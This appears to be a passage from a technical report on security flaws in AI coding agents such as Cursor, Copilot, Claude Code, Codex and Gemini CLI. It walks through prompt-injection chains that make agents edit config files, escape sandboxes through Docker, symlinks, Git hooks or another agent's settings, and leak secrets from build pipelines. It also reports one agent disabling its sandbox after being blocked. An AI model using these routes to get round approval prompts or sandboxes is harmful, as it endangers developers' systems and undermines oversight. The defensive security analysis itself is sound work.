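Rehberger considered the flaw fixed with Microsoft's August updates. VS Code 1.104, which GitHub (2025) announced on 12 September, added a broader safeguard by making Copilot's agent mode ask for confirmation before it changed certain sensitive files. Users could choose which file patterns required confirmation.

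Two months later, Microsoft disclosed two gaps in this safeguard. According to Microsoft's *Sensitive file editing guard bypass* (2025), an agent influenced by planted text could still edit sensitive files. Microsoft fixed this by guarding newly created files in the same way as changes to existing ones. It published another advisory with the same title that day, for a gap it closed by validating the paths given to the editing tools. Cursor had already fixed both kinds of mistake.

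### New files, changed files and misspelled names

Cursor required approval to edit a dotfile, a file whose name starts with a dot and which often holds settings, but not to create one. The CVE Program's *Cursor Agent is vulnerable to prompt injection via MCP Special Files* (2025) explains that an agent could therefore create the file that lists a project's MCP servers without approval, if the project did not already have one. Cursor can start a listed server as a program on the developer's computer, so the agent could choose a program to run.

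The CVE Program's *Cursor Agent is vulnerable prompt injection via Editor Special Files* (2025) reports the same gap for the editor's own settings file. The tool-server flaw scores 8.6 and this one 7.5, mainly because whoever scored them judged that only the tool-server flaw could affect systems beyond Cursor. The same version of Cursor added the missing check for both.

SC Media quotes Aim Labs, which discovered the tool-server flaw, as saying that a suggested edit was saved to disk and started the command "even if the user rejects the suggestion". Cursor therefore had to ask before saving, as well as ask in more cases. Aim reported the flaw on 7 July 2025 and gave 1.3 as the fixed version, but the CVE record and the US National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2025-54135 Detail* (2025) both give 1.3.9. Users should go by 1.3.9.

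In CVE-2025-54136, the user approved a tool server, but Cursor kept the approval after the server's configuration changed. According to the CVE Program's *Cursor's Modification of MCP Server Definitions Bypasses Manual Re-approvals* (2025), a collaborator could get a harmless server approved and later replace its command without triggering a new prompt. The attacker needed permission to change a branch the victim was using, or the ability to write files on the victim's machine. These conditions make the attack harder for a stranger, but an agent that writes project files already meets the second one for everyone who uses it. As with Plugin4Shell, the software never compared what it was about to run with what someone had approved.

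Even a complete list of protected files fails if the harness compares file names differently from the operating system. Windows and macOS normally ignore capitalization in file names, but Cursor's check didn't, so the agent could ask to edit what looked like an unprotected file and the operating system would open the protected one. The CVE Program's *Cursor IDE* (2025) covers this flaw in the editor, and GCVE's *Cursor CLI Agent* (2025) covers it in Cursor's command-line agent. Cursor had written a fix for the command-line agent but hadn't released it when the GCVE record appeared. Lakera, the security company that found the flaw in the editor, says version 1.7 converts paths to a standard form and ignores capitalization when comparing them.

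Changing capital letters is only one way to spell a path differently. The CVE list *cursor* includes two more path flaws on Windows from November 2025, both rated 8.8, and others from June 2026. A more general fix is to find which file the operating system will open and check that file, though links between files can make this check fail too.

The severity scores for these flaws are rough. Tenable's *CVE-2025-59944* (2025) gives the capital-letter flaw 9.8, while the CVE record gives it 8.1. The lower score seems more reasonable, because 9.8 normally means that an attack is simple and needs nothing from the user, and this one works only on certain file systems and after an agent has read an attacker's text. The CVE records for five of the six flaws also include assessments by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, which marked all five as having no known exploitation and being hard to automate,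 but with total impact if an attack succeeds. CISA assessed each flaw within three days of its record's publication, too soon to rule out later attacks.

### Editor features that run programs or fetch addresses

The settings file in CVE-2025-54130 is dangerous even if it contains nothing about the agent. Some ordinary editor settings name a program for the editor to start when needed, such as the one that checks code for errors, so anyone who can write those settings can choose which program the editor starts.

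CVE-2025-49150 involves the way Cursor handled JSON, a common text format for data. A JSON file can give the web address of a schema, which describes what the file should contain, and an editor can download the schema to check the file for mistakes. NVD's *CVE-2025-49150 Detail* (2025) explains that Cursor did this by default, without asking the user. An agent that could write a JSON file could therefore make the editor contact an outside server, and the request could carry private data the agent had read. Blocking the agent's own network access wouldn't have prevented this.

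Cursor fixed the flaw by turning the feature off by default in version 0.51.0. *CVE-2025-49150* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, lists the severity as 5.9. The flaw couldn't run a program by itself, but it could leak data, which may be nearly as serious for a developer whose project contains passwords or keys.

### The IDEsaster study

In December 2025 Marzouk published IDEsaster, a collection of more than 30 flaws found over about six months. An IDE (integrated development environment) is a code editor with tools for building and testing software. The flaws affected Cursor, Windsurf, Kiro, GitHub Copilot, Zed, Roo Code, Junie and Cline, among others. The Hacker News reports that 24 of the flaws had CVE numbers.

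Marzouk looked for attacks in which planted text takes control of the agent's goal, the agent makes a tool call that the product approves automatically, and the call triggers a normal editor feature that leaks data or runs a program. The Hacker News contrasts these with earlier attacks that changed an agent's own configuration. The two kinds overlap, since CVE-2025-53773, the number Rehberger uses for Copilot's approval setting, also appears on the IDEsaster list for changes to editor settings.

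Ten of the 24 CVEs follow three patterns. Three involve the schema download, four involve editor settings that name a program, and three involve files that configure a whole workspace. The total of 30 flaws therefore partly reflects different vendors making the same mistakes.

Marzouk told The Hacker News that several attack chains worked on every AI editor tested. This is good evidence that the problem was widespread and that none of the tested vendors had fully dealt with it, but weaker evidence about products Marzouk didn't test. The article names eight affected products and mentions others. Those eight weren't a random sample of AI editors, and they weren't independent, because Cursor, Windsurf and Kiro are all built on VS Code's code. Even in a random sample, eight affected editors out of eight would be compatible with only about 69% of all such editors being affected, the lower end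 of a one-sided 95% interval.

A product counted as vulnerable if one chain worked, however many attempts that took and whichever model was running, so the result also doesn't measure how often the attacks succeed. Two of the three patterns depended on the agent being allowed to write project files without asking. This was a common default, but a developer who had changed it would have been much safer.

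Vendors also disagreed about what counts as a vulnerability. Anthropic responded to two of the patterns with a security warning for Claude Code, and the schema pattern received a CVE in Cursor but not in Copilot or Kiro. The number of CVEs therefore reflects vendors' policies as well as their code.

Marzouk's explanation for the flaws is that vendors "effectively ignore the base software (IDE) in their threat model", their account of what could attack the product and how. The vendors examined the new agent but assumed that the editor's features were safe because they had been there for years. Those features had always been able to start programs and fetch addresses, but an agent could now operate them by writing a file.

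GitHub's *Safeguarding VS Code against prompt injections* describes a review of the agent's tools to find those that could run code or expose secrets. If Marzouk is right, the file editor is one of those tools, and a reviewer can't tell how dangerous the editor is without also studying every program that reads the files it writes.

These features were never entirely safe. Opening a stranger's project could already run code, which is why VS Code can open unfamiliar projects in Restricted Mode until the developer decides to trust them. The features were reasonably safe as long as the person who trusted a folder also controlled, or at least reviewed, what went into it afterwards. The developer decides whether to trust the folder as it is at the time, but that decision also covers files the agent writes later.

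### When one agent changes another's settings

By September 2025 some vendors had started to protect their agents' own settings. Rehberger's *Cross-Agent Privilege Escalation* (Embrace The Red) showed that this wasn't enough, because Copilot could still write configuration files for Claude Code and Gemini CLI. Many developers use two agents on the same code, often so that one can check the other's work, and the settings for both may be in the same project.

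In the demonstration, planted text led Copilot to add a tool server to Claude Code's configuration. The server's program ran when the developer next used Claude Code. Claude Code could then change Copilot's settings, so each agent would have removed a limit that the other could not remove itself.

Copilot could also write the files that give other agents their standing instructions. This is less directly dangerous than changing their permission rules, because an agent might ignore a bad instruction, but its harness would apply a new rule.

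If each vendor protects only its own files, *n* agents on a machine have *n*(*n* − 1) ways for one to change another's settings, which is 2 for two agents and 12 for four. To close these gaps, each vendor would have to track every other vendor's settings files, including those of products released after its own.

Rehberger reported the attack to Microsoft, which didn't consider it severe enough to fix immediately but said it might improve its protections. This judgment is partly reasonable. The attack requires a successful injection in one agent and a later session with another, and Rehberger demonstrated it without measuring how often it works. But a developer who starts the second agent has no reason to suspect that the first one changed it.

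A flaw from June 2026 did not require a second agent. Claude Code has hooks, which are commands that run automatically at certain points in a session, and a project can define them in its Claude settings. NVD's *CVE-2026-48124 Detail* (2026) reports that Cursor also ran these hooks, without separate approval, when an agent finished its turn. Cursor's agent could therefore escape its sandbox by writing a Claude settings file. Cursor fixed the flaw in version 3.0.0. Its severity score is 8.5, on a newer version of the CVSS scale than the one used for the 2025 scores.

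### Protected paths

The most common fix is a list of files that the agent may not change without approval. Anthropic names five protected folders in Claude Code: `.git` (Git's own data), `.claude`, `.vscode` and `.idea` (settings for Claude Code, VS Code and the JetBrains editors), and `.husky` (scripts for Git to run). Because the list includes other companies' editors, it also helps with the cross-agent problem. Anthropic says each of Claude Code's permission modes has its own rule for writing to protected paths, and the mode that bypasses prompts also skips the prompts for these paths.

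It is hard to know when such a list is complete. Git can run scripts called hooks during routine actions, such as when a developer saves a version of the code. GCVE's *Cursor sandbox escape via Git hooks* (2026) reports that Cursor didn't properly protect Git's settings until version 2.5, in February 2026. Cohen and colleagues then found that Cursor's path rules didn't cover Git data stored in a folder with a different name, which Cursor fixed in version 3.0.0. They also found that Cursor's Python extension would run a copy of Python that the agent had altered inside the project. Cursor has since fixed this too.

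A longer list of protected files means more prompts. *Permission modes*, from the data platform company Snowflake, describes a coding tool that by default also asks before changing files that list a project's software packages and build steps. This is sensible because those files can make a build run almost anything, but adding a package is an ordinary part of fixing a bug. A developer who sees the same prompt many times a day may stop reading it or add an exception. In Snowflake's tool, the last matching pattern applies, so a broad exception at the end of the list can cancel all the protections above it.

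Protection for a path may also apply only to the agent's editing tool. Microsoft's *Secure development with AI in VS Code* warns that requiring approval for sensitive edits doesn't guarantee protection against changes made by commands and other tools. VS Code has an experimental check for commands that write files, but by default it requires approval only for writes it detects outside the workspace, and the settings files at issue are inside the workspace. The developer may also miss such a change afterwards, because the editor's list of pending edits leaves out changes made by commands and scripts, according to Microsoft's *Review and revert agent changes*.

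The protection also depends on how the developer starts a session. According to Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions*, Copilot in VS Code uses manual permissions by default, while the "Allow all" level skips confirmations, including those for file edits. Sessions in a separate worktree always use "Allow all", so a developer who chooses a worktree to be more careful loses the prompts that protect settings files. VS Code can also run Claude and Codex sessions, which have their own permission modes. Microsoft tells users not to assume that a setting for one harness protects another.

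### Asking again after a change

The natural fix for CVE-2025-54136 is to ask the user for approval again when the configuration changes. The harness stores a copy or a fingerprint of the approved configuration and compares it with the current one before each start.

Comparing fingerprints detects only changes to the configuration itself. If the approved configuration starts a script in the project, the agent can edit that script without changing the configuration. A harness could include the script in the fingerprint, but scripts load other scripts, and a project under development changes all the time. Asking the user about every change would produce prompts that nobody could judge.

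VS Code is looser about tool servers. Once the developer trusts a project, its MCP servers can start without a separate prompt, and Microsoft advises people to review the configuration first, "including changes made by others". A colleague's later change can apparently take effect without a new prompt. Cursor treated similar behavior as a vulnerability in 2025. Microsoft does document VS Code's rule, but the rule relies on developers to read configuration files each time they receive someone else's work, and many probably don't.

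### Settings outside the project

Moving a setting out of the project protects it better than guarding it there, because an agent limited to project files can't reach it under any name. Rehberger recommends isolating each agent's configuration for this reason.

VS Code now keeps some of Copilot's permissions outside the project. According to Microsoft, when a developer permanently approves a command or web address on their own machine, VS Code saves the approval in their personal settings, and Copilot sessions don't copy approvals from the project's settings. Users must also confirm a warning the first time they turn on automatic approval for every workspace. Together these changes remove most of what made CVE-2025-53773 so easy to exploit. An older harness in VS Code still supports some approvals stored with the project, but Microsoft plans to remove it in February 2027.

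Some settings have to stay in the repository so that everyone on a team uses the same tool servers or build tasks. The harness then has to determine whether those settings can be trusted. The Hacker News reports a flaw in OpenAI's Codex command-line agent, CVE-2025-61260, in which Codex started the tool servers listed in a project's configuration without asking the user. Storing personal approvals outside the repository would not have prevented this.

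Keeping settings in a different folder doesn't stop a program that runs under the developer's account without a sandbox, since it can usually edit personal settings as easily as project files. VS Code's sandbox for agent commands can help, but Microsoft describes it as a preview on macOS and Linux and as experimental on Windows.

### Files that still run later

The 2025 flaws are fixed in current versions of these products, but new flaws of the same kind kept appearing through the summer of 2026. One in Cursor 3.2.16 for Windows, added to the CVE list in July and rated 8.8, let a malicious program in the project folder run in place of Git.

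Cohen and colleagues found that the agent in Google's Antigravity could write a task file that the editor later ran automatically, even in Secure Mode. Google accepted the report as valid but rated the flaw as difficult to exploit, because the developer first has to trust a repository that contains planted text. The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* reports in the same month that Google had not patched the flaw. Google's reasoning is weak for a coding agent, since developers routinely trust unfamiliar repositories, and planted text can also reach a trusted repository through an issue or a package.

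Cohen and colleagues propose that a code editor record whether the user, the repository or the agent wrote each file, ask before running anything the agent wrote, and apply the agent's own limits to any helper program the editor starts. This addresses the confused deputy directly, because the editor would have a record of whose request it was carrying out. The article reports no test of the idea, and Pillar sells a product that monitors these hand-offs. The record would also have to be preserved when files pass through Git. Once a developer commits a file that the agent wrote, a colleague who downloads it gets a repository file with nothing in it to distinguish the agent's work from the developer's.

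## How approval prompts and sandboxes fail, and how they are repaired

When a coding agent tries to change a sensitive file, its harness can prompt the user for approval, or the operating system can block the write. An approval prompt lets the user decide whether to allow one action, so it depends on the prompt describing that action accurately and the user reading it. A sandbox limits what a program can access while it runs, regardless of what the user or a classifier decided beforehand.

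However, a sandbox has no information about what the user wanted, so it treats good and harmful edits to the same project file alike. It also has no control over outside programs that later read the file.

### What current sandboxes limit

Claude Code and Codex both use Seatbelt, the sandbox that comes with macOS, and bubblewrap on Linux. The sandbox's limits apply to every process a sandboxed command starts, so a script can't escape them by launching another script.

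The table compares four products, based on Anthropic's documentation from October 2026, OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* from June, and August copies of Cursor's *Run Modes* and a post from the code editor Zed.

| | Claude Code | Codex on the user's computer | Cursor | Zed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| On by default | No | Yes | Yes, for commands that can work within its limits | Yes |
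| Tools it covers | Shell | Shell | Shell | Terminal and web fetching |
| Where commands can write | Project and temporary folders | Project and temporary folders | Project | Project, except Git's own data |
| Network | New hosts need approval | Off | Restricted | Off |

A Claude Code user who keeps the defaults has a classifier but no sandbox. If the classifier wrongly approves a command, nothing in the operating system limits the damage. Codex instead runs commands inside a sandbox without review and asks for approval when one needs to leave it. By default the user decides, but a reviewer model can be set to do so instead. Codex's defaults look safer for any mistake that a sandbox can contain, though the agent can still ruin uncommitted work in the project.

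Limits on writing are usually tighter than limits on reading. A sandboxed command in Claude Code can read nearly the whole computer by default, and Anthropic supplies no built-in list of credential files to hide. Cursor also lets its agent read outside the project without approval unless the user chooses a stricter setting. If a command reads a key from a credential file, the network limit has to stop it from sending the key out. Claude Code checks the name of the host a command contacts, but by default it doesn't inspect encrypted traffic. If the user has allowed a site where anyone can open an account, a command could send the key to an attacker's account there.

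The cloud version of Codex installs packages in a setup phase, which has network access and any secrets it needs. Codex removes the secrets before the agent starts, and the agent runs without network access unless the user has enabled it.

A developer may also think a sandbox is running when it isn't. Claude Code has no sandbox on Windows outside the Windows Subsystem for Linux. If a missing component prevents the sandbox from starting, Claude Code by default runs commands without it, but administrators can make Claude Code exit instead.

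Some ordinary tools fail inside a sandbox, so Claude Code lets the model ask to rerun a failed command outside it. In manual mode the user decides, and in auto mode the classifier does. The mode that bypasses prompts allows the rerun without asking. A rule that allows the command also approves the rerun, so a developer who once chose not to be asked about a command again may also have approved running it outside the sandbox. Claude Code's strict mode removes this option. Cursor sends such reruns to its own classifier. Tech Dev Notes' *Cursor Docs* (2026), a log of changes to Cursor's documentation, records that Cursor now describes its classifier and its lists of allowed commands as best-effort guardrails, not hard security boundaries.

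### When the prompt names the wrong file

A symbolic link is a folder entry that points to another file. When a program writes to the link, the operating system normally changes that file. A repository can contain such links, so what looks like a project's settings file may be a link to a file elsewhere on the developer's computer.

*GhostApproval*, published by the security company Wiz on 8 July 2026, describes how six coding tools handled these links. A test repository contained instructions for the agent to edit an apparently harmless project file, and the edit changed a file outside the project. Some of the files Wiz reached this way control remote logins or run whenever a shell opens, so an attacker who can change them can take over the developer's account.

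| Product | What the user saw | Outcome by 8 July 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon Q Developer | An Undo button after the write | CVE-2026-12958, fixed in language server 1.69.0 |
| Cursor | A prompt with the link's name | CVE-2026-50549, fixed in 3.0 |
| Google Antigravity | A prompt with the link's name | Fixed on 22 May |
| Claude Code | A prompt with the link's name | Report rejected, but newer versions warn the user |
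| Windsurf | Accept and Reject buttons after the write | Report acknowledged, no fix announced |
| Augment | No prompt | Report acknowledged, no fix announced |

In Cursor, Antigravity and Claude Code, the user had a real choice but lacked the information needed to make it. Amazon Q and Windsurf changed the file before the buttons appeared. Undoing an edit is good enough for a source file that nobody has run yet, but if the file grants remote access, an attacker may already have used it. Augment did not ask for approval. It also followed links when reading, so it displayed the contents of a fake credentials file from outside the project.

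Wiz found that several of the models had noticed the problem. Claude identified the file in its reasoning as a link to Claude Code's settings, but the approval prompt showed only the link's harmless name. Claude went ahead with the edit despite recognizing the link, so that recognition is a poor reason to rely on the model for warnings. The harness can reliably find a link's target with an ordinary system call.

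Wiz recommends that a harness follow any link to the real file before it asks for approval, warn the user if that file is outside the project, and write nothing until the user agrees. The harness also has to write to the same file it checked. If it looks up the name again after approval, another program may have changed the link since the check.

Turning on Claude Code's sandbox would not have fixed the prompt, because the file-editing tools run outside it. According to Anthropic's documentation from May 2026, a Claude Code permission rule that allows access applies only if it covers both a link and its target, while a deny rule applies if it covers either. A link that leads out of an allowed folder therefore triggers a prompt, which is useful only if it shows where the link leads.

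Anthropic and Wiz disagree about when Claude Code began to show this warning. Wiz submitted its report on 14 February, and Anthropic rejected it the next day. In July, Anthropic told Wiz that the warning had shipped on 5 February, in version 2.1.32, after an internal review. But Wiz says it tested a later version, 2.1.42, and its screenshots show a prompt without the warning. The first warning may have missed some kinds of link. Wiz says that versions from 2.1.173 onward find the real file and warn before writing to sensitive files, so users have a good reason to update, whichever company is right.

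ITPro's *Flaws in some of the most popular AI coding tools* reported no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw outside the tests. An attack would leave few signs that distinguish it from an edit the user approved, so the lack of evidence is only mildly reassuring.

### How carefully people read prompts

Even an accurate prompt works only if the user reads it carefully. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%.

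These rates don't prove that users are careless. Most commands are safe, so even a perfectly attentive person would approve nearly all of them. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, which suggests that people do push back when a dialog gives them something they can judge. (They may also reject a plan just because they prefer a different design.)

Anthropic's experiment is better evidence. The company had a research vendor hire 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and replace one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. The auto mode classifier blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands.

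The testers caught only six commands that the classifier missed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the number of blocked commands from 937 to 943.

The testers worked in a test environment with none of their own files at risk, so they may have been less careful than developers at their own computers. Anthropic also published the result to justify making auto mode the default. But even if developers at work caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still miss more than half.

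Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in the mode that bypasses approval prompts. Nearly half of active command-line users had written a rule that allows some shell commands in advance. Many of these rules let a programming language's interpreter run any script, which is almost the same as allowing everything. Auto mode ignores these broad rules so that the classifier checks the commands they cover.

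In Anthropic's earlier test on 52 real cases where Claude had gone further than the user wanted, the classifier missed 17%. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic says that in most of the misses it examined, the classifier recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. The company doesn't recommend replacing careful review of important infrastructure with auto mode.

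Trajectory Labs separately tested attacks through planted text, and none of 720 attempts succeeded against the Claude models in auto mode. This result shows little about the classifier, because Anthropic's latest models resisted almost all the attacks without it. When they ran with prompts bypassed, only 0.09% of attempts succeeded on average.

In the design Anthropic describes, the classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It deliberately excludes tool results and the agent's explanations, so neither planted text nor the agent's own arguments can easily influence its decisions. It also skips edits inside the project, which developers can review later through version control. This is reasonable for source code, but the review comes too late if another program runs the edited file first.

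### Trusted programs outside the sandbox

In July 2026, Cohen and colleagues at Pillar Security described seven failures in Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Antigravity. In almost every case, the agent didn't have to break the sandbox because a trusted program outside it would carry out the action for it. Four involved project files that an editor or its extensions later acted on, the same type of failure as the writable settings in earlier flaws. The other three came from different mistakes in where the boundary was drawn.

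One issue affected Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI on machines with Docker, a program that runs software in isolated containers. Docker's background service has broad access to the computer and takes requests from other programs through a socket, a local communication channel. A sandboxed agent that could reach the socket could use Docker to do things it could not do itself. In the notation used for effective authority, Docker is a program *p* with a very large *R*(*p*), and blocking the agent's own writes does not reduce it. Pillar lists the issue as fixed and gives one advisory for the three products.

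The repair is to block local sockets unless a task needs one. Codex's optional network filter blocks them all until the user adds a rule to allow one. Claude Code on Linux can block them only with an optional component. Anthropic gives the example of the Linux subsystem on Windows, which starts Windows programs through a socket. Without the component, a sandboxed command there can start a Windows program that runs outside the sandbox.

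Another failure came from a list of commands treated as safe. Codex ran these without approval because they normally only read information. One was a Git command that displays past changes, but certain options let it write files and run other programs. Codex had checked the command's name but not those options. OpenAI fixed the flaw in version 0.95.0 and paid a bounty for a high-severity bug. Under its stricter approval policy, OpenAI now requires approval for Git options that redirect output or override settings.

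Antigravity's macOS sandbox allowed everything except what its developers had blocked, and they had missed some system features that could run programs outside it. Google judged this flaw difficult to exploit, as it did the one involving Antigravity's task file. Cohen and colleagues recommend blocking everything except what the agent needs. This is safer because a forgotten entry then breaks a tool, which somebody notices, instead of leaving a security gap that nobody sees. It also takes more work, and Anthropic describes sandboxing as high-maintenance because each new capability needs configuring.

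Users can create the same kind of hole themselves. Claude Code lets them exclude a tool from the sandbox if it can't work inside. Anthropic warns that if the excluded tool takes its instructions from a file in the project, Claude can write that file and then run the tool with the user's full access. Allowing the tool one more folder or host is often enough to make it work inside the sandbox.

Protecting certain files inside the sandbox reduces the risk from programs that read them later. Claude Code's sandbox blocks changes to its own settings, shell start-up files, editor settings and the parts of Git's data that can start programs. It also blocks files that would make Git treat the project folder as a repository's internal data. Codex follows a pointer to Git's real folder and protects that too. Both measures address Cursor's earlier problem with renamed Git folders.

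### A sandbox around only one agent

A second coding agent is another trusted program outside the boundary. Kaplan (2026), in *Privilege Escalation via Confused Deputies in Coding Agents*, compares this with PowerShell, a Windows command shell that runs a personal start-up script each time it opens. A program with ordinary rights can change that script, which then runs with administrator rights if the user later opens PowerShell as an administrator.

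Kaplan experimented with Claude Code and Codex on Linux. Codex ran in a sandbox and wrote freely inside the project. Claude Code had no sandbox by default but asked for approval more often. Both generally refused to weaken their own settings, yet each could weaken the other's, as Rehberger had shown with different agents six months earlier. Codex's sandbox didn't prevent this because it made Codex's own settings read-only but treated Claude Code's as ordinary project files.

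The agents refused when Kaplan's instructions put the whole plan in one place, because the model recognized an attack. That protection failed when each agent could see only part of the plan. Kaplan doesn't report how often the attack worked, but the way the sandboxes work shows that a boundary is missing.

A sandbox may still leave another coding agent's settings unprotected. Codex's documented list of protected folders covers Git's data and Codex's own settings, but not Claude Code's. The list for Claude Code's sandbox covers two other companies' editors, but not the folder where Codex keeps its project settings. If a developer runs both agents in sandboxes on the same project, each may therefore be able to change the other's settings.

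Both products let an administrator set limits that no project file can override, such as a ban on the mode that bypasses prompts. Kaplan considers this a narrow repair, because someone has to configure it correctly for every agent that might open the project. This repair would at least prevent one agent from removing the other's most important limits. A separate container for each agent, with its own copy of the project, would protect more, as long as nobody copies settings back unchecked.

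### Browsers inside coding tools

Many coding tools now include a browser so the agent can preview a web page it is building. Ordinary browsers treat every page as potentially hostile, so a page can't run commands on the computer, a page opened from a local file can't read the user's other files, and only the browser controls what the address bar shows. Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* reports that Forever Security found that each of five products broke one of these rules. Forever reported some of the flaws to vendors in July 2026.

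| Product | What failed | Status on 29 October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Codex | A local page could read files across the disk | No fix |
| VS Code | A local page could read files across the disk | No fix |
| Claude Desktop | A local page could read files across the disk | Not listed among the open flaws |
| Cursor | A web page could lead to a command on the computer | Fixed on 1 October |
| GitHub Copilot | A page could choose the address on display | Fixed in 1.1.29 on 13 October |

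VS Code and Claude Desktop restricted a local page to its project folder, but the restriction didn't cover background scripts that the page started. A sandbox for shell commands prevents this gap by applying its limits to child processes too, and the browsers needed the same rule. Codex had no folder restriction. In these three products, the developer had to click a link that the assistant offered, and nothing visible happened afterwards.

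In the Cursor and Copilot flaws, as in GhostApproval, the developer saw something harmless that didn't match what was happening. In Cursor, a page displayed an ordinary setup button while the agent read a hidden command behind it. The developer approved the command with one keypress, and when the sandbox blocked it, the agent turned the sandbox off and tried again. Forever notes that this attack didn't work every time. In Copilot, a false address appeared both above a fake login form and in the agent's list of open tabs, so neither the developer nor the agent had correct information to check.

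### What a user accepts by trusting a folder

Anthropic and Microsoft declined Forever's browser reports because the developer had already agreed to trust the project. Anthropic gave Wiz a similar answer in February, writing that the GhostApproval scenario "falls outside our current threat model". The user had trusted the folder at the start of the session and then approved the edit.

The vendors have a reasonable case for asking about trust once, before anything runs. A software project is full of code that developers mean to run, and a malicious project can do harm through its tests or build scripts even without an agent. Checking file names alone can't make a stranger's code safe to run. The developer usually knows where the project came from, which is information the tool lacks. A single trust prompt gives the user a clear decision and the vendor a clear limit on what it has to defend.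 VS Code's Restricted Mode also lets people look at a project they don't trust.

Forever's Gal Weizman replies that an agent is unusable in a project the developer hasn't trusted, "so everyone just hits 'Trust'". Restricted Mode is little help to someone who opened the project to have an agent fix it. If users can't use the product without agreeing to the prompt, their agreement is very weak evidence of what they accept.

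The wording of these prompts supports Weizman's complaint. Help Net Security's *One keypress is all it takes to compromise four AI coding tools* (2026) describes a study by Adversa AI of the command-line agents from Anthropic, Google, Cursor and GitHub. All four preselected the answer that trusts the folder, and trusting it could immediately start programs named in the project's files. Gemini CLI listed those programs by name, Cursor mentioned them in general terms, and Copilot didn't mention them. Claude Code once warned that the project could run code and let users trust the folder without starting its tool servers, but Anthropic removed that option.

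A folder can also stay trusted after its contents change. Codex treats the Downloads folder as trusted once the user has worked there, although websites can save new files to it without asking, according to Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026).

The 97% approval rate is for individual commands, and no vendor has published an approval rate for folder prompts. Still, Anthropic uses the 97% figure to argue that manual approval has become a habit for many people. That argument is hard to reconcile with treating the same kind of click as proof that a user accepted a risk, especially when the prompt named the wrong file.

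The vendors' argument is strongest when a trusted project runs its own code and the prompt made clear that it would. It is much weaker for GhostApproval and the browser flaws, because a user who trusts a project has not thereby agreed to be shown a false description of an edit or to let a preview page read the whole disk. Wiz doesn't claim to have settled the question, but points out that Amazon, Google and Cursor all treated GhostApproval as a flaw and fixed it.

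Anthropic's own decisions have not been clearly consistent either. Claude Code now warns about links, which Anthropic had put outside its threat model. The day after Forever filed its report on Claude Desktop, Noma Security filed one that Anthropic accepted as valid. The two reports may have differed in ways that are not public.

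## Unattended agents in build pipelines

In a build pipeline, a coding agent may start because a stranger opened an issue, and no user is present to answer its prompts. A developer who uses an agent interactively at least chooses to trust a folder or approve an edit.

A build pipeline is a series of automatic steps that test, build and release software. On GitHub, a project defines these steps in files called workflows, which also name the event that starts them. Each job in a workflow runs on a temporary machine called a runner. Teams now add agents to workflows to sort new issues, fix failing tests and review pull requests, which are proposed changes to the code. The issue about the failing test could therefore start an agent automatically, moments after its author posts it.

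### What the job adds to the agent's authority

*GitInject* (2026), a study of prompt injection in build pipelines, lists the powers an agent gets from its workflow rather than from its own rules. The agent has a token for the repository, can post comments that every contributor sees, and can run shell commands on the runner. In some configurations it can also start other workflows.

Those rules still determine which tool calls the harness will run. But nobody is there to approve calls during a run, so the workflow's author has to approve in advance everything the agent may need, and many projects keep the vendor's defaults.

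Let *J* be the set of actions that the job's credentials and runner make possible, and *H* the set that the harness lets through. If the harness works as designed, the agent's effective authority is

*E* = *J* ∩ *H*.

Suppose the job's token can read code, label issues, change code and publish releases, but the harness allows the agent only to read code and label issues. If a flaw lets the agent run any program, it can do all four. A stolen token is worse, because the thief can use it from another computer, where the harness isn't running.

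### Novee's tests on the vendors' own repositories

Elad Meged of Novee Security looked for such flaws in Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Codex, and presented the results at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026. Meged tested each product in its vendor's own repository with default settings. Witts (2026) points out in *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* that the vendors therefore couldn't blame a user's configuration.

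| Product | Safeguard that failed | What an attacker could reach | Repair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code (three flaws, one of them CVE-2026-54316) | Checks on commands and web hosts approved in advance | The runner, API keys and GitHub tokens | Several patches |
| Gemini CLI (severity 10.0) | Hiding secrets from the agent, and a list of allowed commands | API keys, GitHub tokens and the main repository | A new trust model for runs without a user |
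| Codex | Separation between two runs | The instructions of a run that held a GitHub token | Separate jobs |

Claude Code's GitHub action approved some Git commands in advance and ran 23 checks on them for hidden commands, but the checks missed an ordinary Git option that specifies a program to run. OpenAI had made the same kind of mistake with Codex's list of safe commands.

Anthropic then removed general shell access. Claude Code still ran more than 40 read-only commands without approval, but only those on a shorter list had to stay inside the project folder. A command missing from that list could read the job's secrets, and a reporting feature published the result. Anthropic first said the folder limit was never meant as a security barrier, but later closed the reporting route.

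Meged found another way to leak secrets through web requests. Claude Code could fetch pages from about 98 approved hosts without asking permission. One was Hugging Face, where anyone can publish AI models and see how often they have been downloaded. The pattern of the agent's downloads was enough to reveal a key, so an approved host can leak a secret even if it accepts no uploads. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、Google、OpenAIのコーディングエージェントに重大な脆弱性 認証情報窃取などの恐れ* (2026) reports that CVE-2026-54316 is hard to exploit because it also requires misuse of an outside service, which suggests that this CVE number refers to the flaw Meged found.

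The patches took about three months. The early ones left the secrets where the agent could still read them, so Meged only had to find a new way to get them out.

Google used its own action to sort each new issue in its repository, and the action ran Gemini CLI in a mode that approves every tool call. The software removed the job's secrets from the process that ran the agent's commands, but that process could read them from its parent process. The list of allowed commands didn't help, because Gemini CLI checked it while setting up the tools but didn't enforce it when they ran. According to *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents* (Underhill, 2026), Google itself rated the flaw 10.0, the highest possible score. This rating deserves more weight than most because a vendor has little reason to exaggerate a flaw in its own product.

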